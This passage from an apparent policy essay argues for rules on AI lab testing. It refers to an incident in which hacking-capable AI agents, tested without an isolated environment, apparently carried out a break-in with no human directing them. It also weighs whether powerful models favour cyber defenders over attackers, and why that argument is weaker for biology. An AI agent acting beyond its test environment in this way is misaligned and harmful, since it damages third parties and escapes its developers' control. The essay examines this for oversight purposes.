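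Anthropic's four cases support OpenAI on that point, but they are a better argument for rules covering every lab than for excusing one. The net-safety argument doesn't help OpenAI much either, because even if ChatGPT does far more good than harm, its users would lose very little if OpenAI tested its agents in a more secure environment. A safer alternative was available, as it was for Guidant's unsold defibrillators.

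The incident happened during testing, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for some development work, such as large training runs. A narrower rule could require an independent check that the test environment is isolated before a company tests agents that can hack. Bonta's suit may establish some duties of this kind, but a court can do so only after the harm, and a verdict could take years.

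### Whether powerful models help defenders more

Supporters of wide release often argue that powerful models help defenders more than attackers. This is the net-safety argument applied to security, and it is somewhat persuasive for software. A company can search its own code before selling it, often knows the code better than an intruder, and can send one fix to millions of customers. An attacker who later finds the same flaw cannot exploit it on the fixed machines.

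The advantage of giving defenders early access depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose a model finds a flaw in widely used software, and operators repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. If everyone gets the model on the same day, every vulnerable system is exposed when attackers start. If defenders get it a month early, half are still exposed, and if they get it three months early, one-eighth are. A hospital that never updates its equipment does not benefit from the head start.

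This supports giving defenders early access, roughly as a limited preview for trusted partners can, but not immediate release to everyone. A long delay is also risky, because attackers may get similar abilities from another model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves out open models and depends on voluntary cooperation, so it was never likely to restrain advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. If a comparable open model is three months away, holding back an American model for a year would leave many defenders without help for nine months after attackers had it.

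The argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can distribute a fix overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and give to people, and an epidemic can spread in the meantime. A model that helps attackers and defenders equally could therefore still favor the attackers. The argument does not apply to the July break-in, because no human attacker was using the agents.

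Developers who claim that a model helps software defenders more than attackers should be able to support this with figures, such as how many serious flaws defenders have found with the model, how many of those they fixed before anyone exploited them, and how many attacks used it. Even good figures on software would not justify releasing the model's biological abilities, which developers can often restrict separately and should have to justify separately.
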